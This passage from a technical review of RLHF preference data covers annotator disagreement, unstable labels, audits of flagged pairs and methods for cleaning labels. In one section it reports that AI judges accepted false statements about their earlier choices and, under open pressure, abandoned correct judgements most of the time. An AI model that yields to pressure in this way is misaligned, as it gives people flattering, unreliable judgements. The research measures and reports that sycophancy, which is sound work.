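Frozen representations therefore contain some information about which responses divide people. But the network also produced separate peaks for more than a third of the responses on which people roughly agreed. Using the peaks to predict whether ratings differ by at least two points gives an AUROC of about 0.59 for helpfulness, in the same range as the earlier distributional models. The frozen model had also been through preference training, and alignment can erase the structure behind some groups' preferences.

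The correctness column suggests that the peaks don't distinguish honest disagreement from error. Correctness depends far less on taste than helpfulness does, so more of the disagreement about it should come from annotators who missed something. Yet human ratings were at least two points apart about as often for correctness (42 percent of responses) as for helpfulness (43 percent), and the network's peaks followed both equally well.

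Other recent results also suggest that disagreement is only partly predictable. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted how much people's ratings of offensive and toxic language would vary. Their predictions correlated moderately with the real variance, but tended to underestimate opposition on items that split people into opposing camps, which are the items a developer would most want to protect from deletion. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) describes using text embeddings to find where an AI judge's ratings will differ from human ones. This helps check the judge, but doesn't show where people differ from each other.

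Annotator identities offer a way past the limits of a spread. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes a family of models that predict each label as

P(label | h, e)

where h represents the item and e is a learned vector for the annotator. Two people can then differ predictably on the same item. Such models put to use the fact that lasting tastes recur across an annotator's labels, while careless choices don't.

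### A test with verified errors and verified variation

To test whether a detector separates errors from honest disagreement, researchers need data in which someone has verified both. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides such a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. This closely matches the earlier definition of a wrong label.

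Errors and valid disagreement were both common in the small dataset that Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied. Of the 878 different labels across its items, 129 (14.7 percent) were errors. After they removed these, the average item still had 1.5 valid labels.

They then ranked the 878 labels by several measures of suspicion and counted the errors among the top 100:

| Ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
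|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Nearest neighbours by loss during training | 18 |
| Low average probability during training | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest annotators gave the label | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

Low probability during training, the equivalent of a negative reward gap, did only a little better than chance. The neighbour method compared how the loss on each label changed during training, not where the texts lay in representation space. It did worse, even though it had access to verified errors in half of the data. About half to two thirds of the top 100 labels in these training-based rankings were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer, so the rankings flagged more honest variation than error.

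A stronger model trained on ordinary data might do better, because this one was small and trained only on these 500 items, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues had drawn from a collection chosen for its disagreement. The training signal was also more useful when combined with votes. Using it to break ties between labels with equal numbers of votes raised average precision, a measure of the whole ranking, from 40.8 to 50.4, the best result in the study.

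Nobody appears to have run a test like this on preference pairs, using overlap in a model's representations to measure how suspect each label is. Annotators would have to explain their choices between responses, then return weeks later and say which choices they still stand by.

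## When annotators contradict themselves

Unstable labels, like the one for the two rental-contract summaries, fit neither view of disagreement, because both assume the annotator had a preference to record.

### Preferences formed while answering

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked at different times, were almost uncorrelated. He called answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other picture. Participants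 pointed out the switch only 13 percent of the time, and otherwise usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their choices.

### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the face experiment with preference pairs. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and justified half of their choices on separate pages that showed only one response. On four of each worker's ten pages, Wu showed the rejected response under a heading that said the worker had selected it. The workers did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent). One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped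 response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

In 21 percent of the swaps, the worker's justification drew on the response shown. In 34.5 percent, it drew on the response the worker had originally chosen, and in 35.5 percent it was too vague to match either.

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the experiment with photographs and faces, measured participants' pupils, and afterwards asked which pairs had been switched. Participants correctly identified 65.5 percent of the switches they hadn't reported (83 percent for photographs, but only 29 percent for faces), and their pupils had generally widened at unreported switches too. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the switch was part of the task.

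A swap can shift a preference, but perhaps not for long. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), participants later rated each face separately. They rated the faces they had originally chosen 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected ones in ordinary trials, but only 0.38 above after a swap. About two weeks later the differences were 0.54 and 0.55, so the swap's effect had disappeared and participants still preferred their original choices.

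The 91 percent is not an error rate for labels, because Wu's workers had already clicked on their choice before the swap, and a real annotation platform would have stored that click correctly. The workers agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement between different people, not how often anyone would contradict themselves, though Wu takes it as a sign that many labels may be unstable. The experiment is more relevant to rechecking labels. Annotators who see their recorded choice may defend it even if it was a misclick, so a retest has to hide it.

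Wu gave fifteen AI judges a similar test. Each model compared 200 HH-RLHF pairs and explained its choices, and the next message falsely described the response it had rejected as its choice. Nine models accepted the false description at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33.0 percent. The models could reread their earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only the choice and no reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent in DeepSeek-R1.

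Wu also tested open pressure on thirteen of the models, naming the choice correctly but urging the model to reconsider. This worked far better, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4 percent. All fifteen models are older or smaller than today's best. Still, a developer who asks an AI judge for a second opinion on a label shouldn't reveal which response the annotator chose.

### Half the margin, most of the accuracy

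Wu then tested what unreliable labels do to a reward model, by randomly swapping labels among HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. The two models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average reward gap on 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels. By Wu's estimate, the margin fell to half its original value when 16.3 percent of the training labels were swapped for DeBERTa, and 32.6 percent for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs fell much more slowly:

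| Training labels swapped | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Test pairs whose predicted winner changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and randomly swapping labels shrinks a reward gap long before it reverses it. Suppose 90 percent of labels favour A-type responses in some class of pairs. A Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Swapping 20 percent of the labels lowers A's share to 74 percent and the gap to 1.05, but the model still ranks A first every time.

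Changes on individual pairs also mostly cancel out in the accuracy figure. At 10 percent swaps, the predicted winner changed on 11.3 percent of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. So about 6.1 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong, and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

A smaller margin isn't harmful in itself, since halving every gap leaves the ranking intact. The drop in accuracy is also more significant than Wu's abstract suggests in calling accuracy "virtually unchanged". When 50 percent of the labels are swapped, they contain no information and the model can only guess, so 17.4 points is its whole advantage over guessing. At 30 percent it has lost about a quarter of that. In practice, a developer has no clean version of the dataset to compare with, so low accuracy and a small margin could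 equally mean that the pairs are hard. The test that most reliably exposed 10 percent corruption required several models trained on clean labels and several trained on corrupted ones.

Wu suggests Gemma tolerated more swaps because it is larger. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that fits the label proportions perfectly loses at least half its margin once a quarter of the labels are swapped. Gemma's 32.6 percent exceeds that limit, so it must partly reflect imperfect training or the curve Wu fitted to five noise levels.

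The models relied more on length as more labels were swapped. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10 or 20 percent swapped, and 0.29 with 30 percent. This is probably because noise makes every pattern harder to learn, but affects a simple pattern that appears throughout the data less than subtler ones. Wu also reports a correlation of 0.39 with 50 percent swapped, but this is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation was 0.15, no higher than with the original labels. Since labels swapped half the time contain no information about length, the model can't have learned to rank longer responses higher from the annotators.

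Finally, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. That model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random response, and the gain shrank to nothing when half the labels were swapped. The scores that the corrupted models gave their own picks kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching them would have seen steady improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the unswapped model because it judged its own picks.

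### Scoring annotators for consistency

Random swaps only simulate annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for real contradictions in PRISM, where participants score responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

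The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task confusion and one as a real but unsettled view. All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were non-attitudes, but this was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers used that label when they couldn't imagine a stable preference about the content. A careless drag of the slider would look the same as a non-attitude. The study also gives no usable rate of contradiction, because the main text reports differences of 15 points or more in 20 percent of similar PRISM prompt pairs, while an appendix reports 55 percent at the same similarity threshold.

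To score whole annotators, they used Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

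A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The ratio doesn't compare repeated judgements, so it can make careful annotators look inconsistent. Suppose an annotator rates five prompts about weapons 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a history question to a request for instructions. The variance is 800, and if it is also 800 for random sets, the ratio is 1. Another annotator rates all five 90 and gets a ratio of 0. Both might give the same ratings again next month. The prompts in PluriHarms range from harmless to dangerous by design, so a thoughtful annotator's ratings should often vary within a theme.

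Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the half of annotators who were less consistent by this ratio reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Their appendix, however, gives 17 reversals for that filter, which is 11.3 percent of the 150 prompts. Keeping only the less consistent half reversed another 11, and the two counts together equal 18.7 percent of the prompts, close to the reported figure. They report no comparison with removing half the annotators at random, which would also reverse some verdicts, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

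The direction of the change is more worrying than its size, because the filter may be removing a point of view. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and the ratio's correlation with an annotator's average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the less consistent annotators as unstable and permissive, but people who distinguish between requests will get high ratios and low averages, while people who condemn whole topics will get the reverse. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so checking that the remaining annotators are demographically balanced wouldn't reveal whose views were lost. Whether such filtering improves a reward model is still untested.

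### Neither a mistake nor a minority

Treating dissent as error is a problem when labels are unstable. The rental summaries have no true label to restore, so flipping the recorded one replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Discussion might produce agreement, but it could also create a preference that nobody had before.

A label that the same annotator might later reverse is just as much of a problem for people who want to preserve dissent. A model that learns separate preferences for each group could infer that one group values completeness and another values accuracy, when the same people would switch between the two within a day. Preserving the supposed minority's preference would then not protect anyone's actual view.

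Unstable labels can still be informative in bulk. Someone who would choose the accurate summary seven times out of ten has a mild preference for it, which Bradley-Terry can represent as a modest reward gap. That preference may also depend on how the developer asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether developers can influence people to express preferences that better fit an assumed model. More consistent answers obtained this way would be easier to learn from, but they could partly reflect how the developer asked.

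Retests also miss consistent differences in how annotators interpret the task, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledged. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who always reads "helpful" as informative and another who always reads it as emotionally supportive.

### Whether unstable labels lie in the overlap

If many annotators waver over the same trade-off, similar pairs will end up with opposite labels, so unstable labels should often lie in the overlap. But annotators without a preference may choose by something other than content quality, such as position or length. If they pick whichever response is on the left, their labels will be random with respect to content and add to the overlap. If they pick the longer response, similar pairs will get matching labels, which will look consistent even though the annotators had no preference.

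No study seems to have compared annotators' repeat choices with overlap in a model's representations. The closest evidence is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where annotators repeated 17 of 29 slight preferences and 34 of 46 strong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so people changed their choices even when the responses were far from identical, though some may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their preference. People can be much more consistent on other questions about response pairs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original.

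Choice-blindness studies offer weaker hints. Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to report a switch when they had little confidence in their choice. Similarity between the options also made people less likely to report a switch for faces, but not for photographs. Taya and colleagues found no effect of similarity. Wu reports that AI judges accepted a false choice more readily when their preference was weak, but Wu counted a preference as weak when the model had disagreed with the human label, which doesn't measure the model's confidence.

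Wu argues that instability on close pairs would be especially damaging. Swapping the 30 percent of labels with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite, since flipping a label on a truly close pair barely changes the loss. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that flipping just 5 percent of labels with large reward gaps did severe damage. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were calculated, so the pairs with small margins may not have been the ambiguous ones.

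## Auditing the flagged pairs

A negative or near-zero reward gap doesn't show why a label looks odd. To find out, a developer has to ask people to judge some of the flagged pairs again without telling them which response the first annotator chose.

### Flagged pairs and controls

The audit needs a sample of flagged pairs and a random sample from the same dataset, so that we can tell whether annotators reject flagged labels more often than others. New annotators rejected 47 of the 100 labels that Min and colleagues had flagged for length bias, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

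Controls should go through every step that the flagged pairs do. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for top-rated HelpSteer2 responses that, when shown to a language model as examples, made it worse at predicting other top-rated responses. They matched these with similar responses with very low ratings and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether both had the same flaw. Gemini confirmed a shared flaw in 18 of 70 flagged matches (25.7 percent), but in only 4 of 70 matches made the same way from unflagged responses (5.7 percent). Gemini is also a model, and people have not yet confirmed that these are labeling errors.

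An audit that covers only flagged examples will miss any mistake the detector shares with the annotators. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models relabel four datasets about factual consistency. Two experts, who saw neither answer, then re-judged every example where the models disagreed with the original label. The original label was wrong in 28 to 62 percent of these cases, depending on the dataset. But the researchers assumed the label was right where the models agreed with it.

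They also found that the models were right more often when they were more confident. Above 95 percent confidence, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were errors. The error rate among the strongest flags will overstate the rate among the rest, so an auditor should sample weak flags as well as strong ones.

### How many pairs to check

If a share p of n randomly drawn pairs turns out to have a wrong label, the 95 percent margin of error is about

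1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 pairs, a rate of 47 percent has a margin of about 10 points, and a rate of 13 percent has a margin of about 7. The difference between them is 34 points, give or take 12. Halving these margins takes four times as many pairs. Ratios are less certain. Song and colleagues' flagged matches had 4.5 times the error rate of their controls, but the controls had only four confirmed errors, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13.

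The sample size depends on how large a difference the auditor needs to detect. The table gives the number of pairs required in each sample for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference:

| Error rate in controls | Error rate in flagged pairs | Pairs needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 47% | 25 |
| 33% | 55% | 76 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |

The first two rows use the rates Min and colleagues found for length and sycophancy bias. A detector that raises the error rate by only half needs a much larger audit than the detectors in those rows.

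The simple formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors in 100 pairs, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. Nahum and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates exact limits and avoids this problem. All these figures are valid only if the pairs are independent, so the auditor should take at most one pair from each conversation and spread the sample across annotators.

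### Collecting fresh judgements

The auditor mixes the two samples and puts the responses in random order. The auditor also hides the original choice, because people often defend a choice they believe they made. Each judge picks a response or declares a tie, says how strong the preference is, and gives a one-sentence reason.

One fresh judgement per flagged pair isn't enough. When people without AI tools re-annotated the verified pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they matched the verified label only 76 to 81 percent of the time. At 78 percent, a single judge would reject 22 of every 100 correct labels. A majority of five such judges would reject about 7 if their mistakes were independent. Adding AI assistance and retrieved examples raised agreement to between 84 and 93 percent, but the original verification also used AI help, which probably favours that method.

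Careless judges can make a detector look better than it is. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated an earlier audit of labels that confident learning had flagged in film and product reviews. Five workers read each review, and a flag counted as correct if fewer than three supported the original label. The researchers suspected fraud in the earlier audit because some workers had answered implausibly fast, so they added stricter quality checks. The share of flags judged correct fell from 55 to 41 percent for film reviews and from 73 to 51 percent for product reviews.

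Even the lower figures combine two outcomes. At least three workers agreed on a replacement label for only 14 percent of the flagged film reviews. For another 27 percent, no label had a majority, possibly because the review was ambiguous. Preference audits should report these outcomes separately.

Some pairs should also go back to the original annotator a few weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* describes such repeats, along with catch items that pair two identical responses to check whether an annotator is paying attention.

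*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends rewording some items. One PluriHarms annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, and a reworded version of much the same request 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. These checks miss a consistent misreading of the task, which annotators' written reasons can sometimes expose.

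### Sorting the pairs

The rules in the table below assume five new judges and an original annotator who sees the pair twice more. After the second repeat viewing, that annotator reads the reasons given for both responses, without names or vote counts, and says whether the original label still makes sense. The auditor works down the table and stops at the first row that fits. The thresholds are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested them on preference data.

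| Verdict | Fresh judges | Original annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | At least three declare a tie | Not needed |
| Label stands | At least four make the recorded choice | Not needed |
| Unstable label | Any other result | Chooses differently on the two returns |
| Wrong label | At least four choose the other response | Chooses the other response both times, or withdraws the label after reading the reasons |
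| Contested pair | Judges accept reasons on both sides | Repeats the recorded choice and stands by it |

Pairs that fit no row need more judges. Suppose the red-wine pair enters the audit with the tumble-dryer answer, which recommends a hot wash, recorded as chosen. Four judges prefer the cold-water answer because heat sets the stain, and the fifth prefers the hot wash because "hot water cleans better". The original annotator doesn't know that heat sets the stain, and picks the hot wash both times the pair is shown again. So far the label looks like a stable minority preference. The annotator then reads about the effect of heat and withdraws the choice, so the audit concludes that the label is wrong.

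The wedding-guest pair, by contrast, is contested. Three judges prefer sympathy and two prefer practical advice, the original annotator makes the same choice twice, and each side finds the other's reasons sensible.

An auditor who skipped the last column and relied on votes alone would mark many honest choices as wrong. If 70 percent of careful people prefer one response, at least four of five judges will choose it 53 percent of the time, so about half of the minority's labels would count as wrong. Requiring at least nine of ten judges to agree would lower this to 15 percent. When the dataset doesn't identify annotators, the auditor can ask the fresh judges to repeat their own choices, and call a label wrong only if they identify a fault that someone can check.

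The test for instability also misses about half of the annotators who choose at random, because they give the same answer on both returns half the time. The true number of these annotators is about twice the number the test finds. The rules are therefore more reliable for estimating shares across a batch than for judging a single pair.

### What VariErr NLI adds

The step in which annotators reconsider their labels comes from *VariErr NLI*, the sentence-inference dataset described earlier. For its 500 items, Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected 1,933 explanations of labels and then 7,732 judgements of those explanations. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or about 20 minutes per item across all annotators. Chat responses are much longer than these sentences, so a similar audit of preference pairs would take more time.

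The annotators stood by 89 percent of their own explanations. Removing the explanations that their own writers had rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69.

Annotators sometimes disagree with their peers about whether their own labels are valid. In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints could cost only 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, although two of the other three accepted the annotator's explanation for it. The dataset counts the label as an error.

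The automatic detectors were weak across the whole ranking, not just in the top 100. Chance gives an average precision of 14.7. The three detectors based on training behaviour scored between 17.7 and 22.8, GPT-4 scored 31.3, and counting approvals from the other annotators scored 46.5. Legitimate disagreement between annotators doesn't explain all the false alarms, because between 18 and 30 of each training-based detector's top 100 were valid labels on items with only one valid answer.

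A reanalysis supports asking annotators about their own labels. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This result is partly circular, because they used the annotation patterns to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that annotators would reject their own label were about a third lower on those items. An auditor who counts disagreement with the majority as error will therefore flag labels most often on ambiguous items, where annotators are more likely to stand by their choices.

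How often annotators reject their own labels also varies by person. Chew and colleagues estimate that an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average would reject about 21 percent of their own labels, while one who is one standard deviation more lenient would reject about 2 percent. These figures are rough because the study had only four annotators, but they are a good reason to use fresh judges as well.

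No public preference dataset seems to include both verified errors and verified disagreement. Fang and colleagues use four datasets with several annotations per pair (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM), which record how people split but not which choices they would withdraw. The data for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* include optional notes but only 75 repeat choices.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a simpler rule that a label is an error if the chosen response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. But if the grade and the choice came from different people, the mismatch could be an ordinary disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping annotators' disagreements in preference data, and says that distinguishing them from errors is a practical challenge.

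### Injected flips

A cheaper test is to reverse some labels on purpose and count how many the detector finds. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) describes an early version that flipped a random 10 percent of the labels in a spam-filtering dataset and simulated a reviewer who corrected every flipped label they reached. Reviewing examples in order of influence repaired the data with fewer checks than reviewing them in order of training loss or at random. The test measures recall exactly, but it can understate precision because it counts labels that were already wrong as false alarms when the detector finds them.

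The more serious problem is that uniformly random flips are easy to find. In the earlier example with two clusters and a random flip rate of 10 percent, the best possible detector flagged about 6 percent of labels and found 46 percent of the flips, and 74 percent of its flags were correct. If the flip rate is instead proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of preferring response A, it is 22 percent in the middle of the overlap and close to zero deep inside each cluster, but still 10 percent overall. No label then has more than a 47 percent chance of being a flip. A detector that flags the same number of labels would find just over a quarter of the flips, and fewer than half of its flags would be correct. The AUROC reflects little of this change, falling only from 0.92 to 0.89.

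Real mistakes resemble the second case more than the first. Chong and colleagues found that randomly flipped labels had distinctively high losses, while the losses on errors people had made overlapped heavily with those on correct labels. They suggest making tests harder by replacing final labels with labels from annotators who disagreed, or with all of one worker's dissenting labels. That works for grammar, where experts can establish the right answer. In MultiPref, many dissenting labels are honest preferences, so a detector would score well on such a test by finding minority preferences.

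### FA-DPO's harder flips

Xu and colleagues created a different kind of hard test for FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), their method described earlier. Its logistic model gives each pair a flip probability of

ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

where h is a list of features and ω and ω₀ are learned weights. For length, the features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between them. The method computes similar pairs of features from the model's log-probabilities and its implicit rewards. It then fits the recorded labels using the flip formula given earlier, with ε in place of a constant rate.

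Estimating ε is difficult because either the language model or the flip model can account for a surprising label. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so Xu and colleagues fit the flip model early in training as a warm-up, then update the two models in turn. With 20 percent of labels flipped in HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, accuracy on clean pairs was 97 to 99 percent with the warm-up and 77 to 85 percent without it.

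To create the flips, they start with a random logistic model of the same form and adjust it until the desired share of pairs has a flip probability of at least 0.8. They then flip exactly those pairs. If the model gives high probabilities to long responses, for example, every pair above a certain length gets the wrong label. Ordinary DPO seems to learn these flips as if they were real preferences:

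| Labels flipped in HH_Golden | Accuracy on clean pairs, DPO | Accuracy on clean pairs, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

DPO's accuracy falls at almost the same rate as the share of correct labels, as it would if the model had learned the reversed preference wherever the labels were reversed. Its reward gaps would then agree with most of the flipped labels, and so would the labels of neighbouring pairs if the representation kept long and short pairs apart. A detector that passed a test with random flips could therefore miss nearly all of these flipped labels.

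The features that help FA-DPO recover these flips stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the flip probability can't depend on which response is better. That excludes one-sided mistakes such as Min and colleagues' injected length bias. A thorough test would therefore include one-sided flips as well as random flips, flips near the boundary and flips like Xu and colleagues'.

FA-DPO also did better than DPO on UltraFeedback with no added label flips, scoring 73.1 percent against 68.2 percent. This doesn't show that the pairs with high estimated flip probabilities had wrong labels, because nobody relabelled them.

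### Signs that a detector has failed

If flags cluster by length or topic, the detector may only be picking up those features, even when the audit finds more errors among flagged pairs than among controls. Suppose 35 percent of labels on long pairs and 6 percent on short ones are wrong, whether or not the detector flags them. If 80 percent of flagged pairs and 30 percent of controls are long, reviewers will find errors in 29 percent of the flagged pairs and 15 percent of the controls. The error rate is about twice as high among flagged pairs, but selecting pairs by length alone would have worked as well. Reviewers can detect this problem by comparing flagged pairs with controls of similar length and topic.

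Flags may cluster by annotator for several reasons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with an annotator's state during the work. Flags concentrated late in long sessions would fit this explanation, and the annotator would probably reverse many of those choices after a rest. If the flags are spread evenly across an annotator's sessions and the annotator makes the same choices weeks later, the flagged labels probably reflect a point of view. When flags fall mostly on one group of annotators, the fresh judges should include members of that group, or the audit will reproduce the majority's preferences.

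Flags can also depend on the choice of model or layer. Two unrelated detectors that each flag 5 percent of the data will share about 5 percent of their flags by chance. If two layers of the same model share little more than that, most of the flags depend on which layer was used. The auditor should then check whether pairs flagged in both layers have a higher error rate than pairs flagged in only one.

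The developer can also shuffle the labels, run the detector again and count how many of the original flags return. If the detector flags 5 percent of pairs each time, about 5 percent of the original flags would return by chance. If 60 percent return, the detector is mostly responding to something in the text, such as length or an unusual topic, and would flag those pairs whichever response the annotator had chosen.

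## Removing, flipping, softening or keeping a flagged pair

Suppose 13 percent of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs are wrong, the rate at which new annotators rejected random labels in Min and colleagues' length audit. Suppose also that a detector flags 60 percent of the 1,300 wrong labels and 20 percent of the 8,700 correct ones. It then flags 780 + 1,740 = 2,520 pairs, and 31 percent of them are mislabeled.

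If the developer removes the flagged pairs, 520 of the remaining 7,480 labels are wrong, an error rate of 7.0 percent. Flipping them instead corrects 780 labels but makes 1,740 correct ones wrong, which raises the error rate to 22.6 percent.

### How accurate the flags need to be

Flipping reduces the number of wrong labels only when more than half of the flags are right. Reviewers rejected about 42 percent of the flagged labels in Zhu and colleagues' toxicity data, and 47 and 55 percent in Min and colleagues' two audits, so real detectors' flags are right roughly half the time. Flipping would match the 7.0 percent error rate of removal only if 93 percent of the flags were right.

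Removal can work with much less accurate flagging. It reduces the error rate whenever flagged labels are wrong more often than labels in general. Pairs flagged only because they lie in the overlap may not meet even this condition, since random flips are no more common there than elsewhere.

Removal lowers the error rate but also discards 1,740 correct labels, so it may not improve the dataset. As in Im and Li's theory, random flips shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e, so n labels with error rate e are about as informative as n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. By the same rule, the best weights for combining two groups of labels are proportional to each group's 1 − 2e. This value is 0.38 for flagged pairs and 0.86 for the others, so a flagged pair should get 0.44 times the weight of an unflagged one.

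| Treatment | Pairs left | Error rate | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 13.0% | 5,480 |
| Remove flagged pairs | 7,480 | 7.0% | 5,540 |
| Flip flagged pairs | 10,000 | 22.6% | 3,000 |
| Give flagged pairs a weight of 0.44 | 10,000 | 13.0% | 5,910 |

Removing a quarter of the pairs adds only about 1 percent to the dataset's value, while reducing their weight instead adds 8 percent. This assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to content. If the errors all favour longer responses, they don't cancel out, and removing them adds more value.

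### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

The most complete comparison of removal and flipping is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li (2025) introduced at the NeurIPS conference in *Clean First, Align Later*. Ten of its 13 methods come from five detectors, each with a version that removes flagged pairs and a version that flips them:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags a pair if the rejected one scores higher.
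- Eight models trained on the dataset supply an average reward gap, and the method flags the pairs with the lowest gaps.
- A committee of six public reward models votes, and the method flags a pair if all six prefer the rejected response.
- The same committee votes, but more than half is enough.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response, and the method flags pairs where this measure differs least, chosen minus rejected.

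The other three methods only remove data. Two keep the prompts with the most topic tags or the most varied ones, and the third drops pairs whose prompt is uninformative or too easy. None of the 13 methods uses representation geometry.

For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. A separate reward model scored the resulting model's answers. GPT-4o also compared them with answers from a model trained on the uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts, and Yeh and Li report how often the cleaned model won or tied. That second measure flatters cleaning, because two equally good models that tie on 20 percent of prompts would each get 60 percent. The table therefore gives the average rewards, with removal first and flipping second:

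| Detector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Committee, unanimous | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Committee, majority | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
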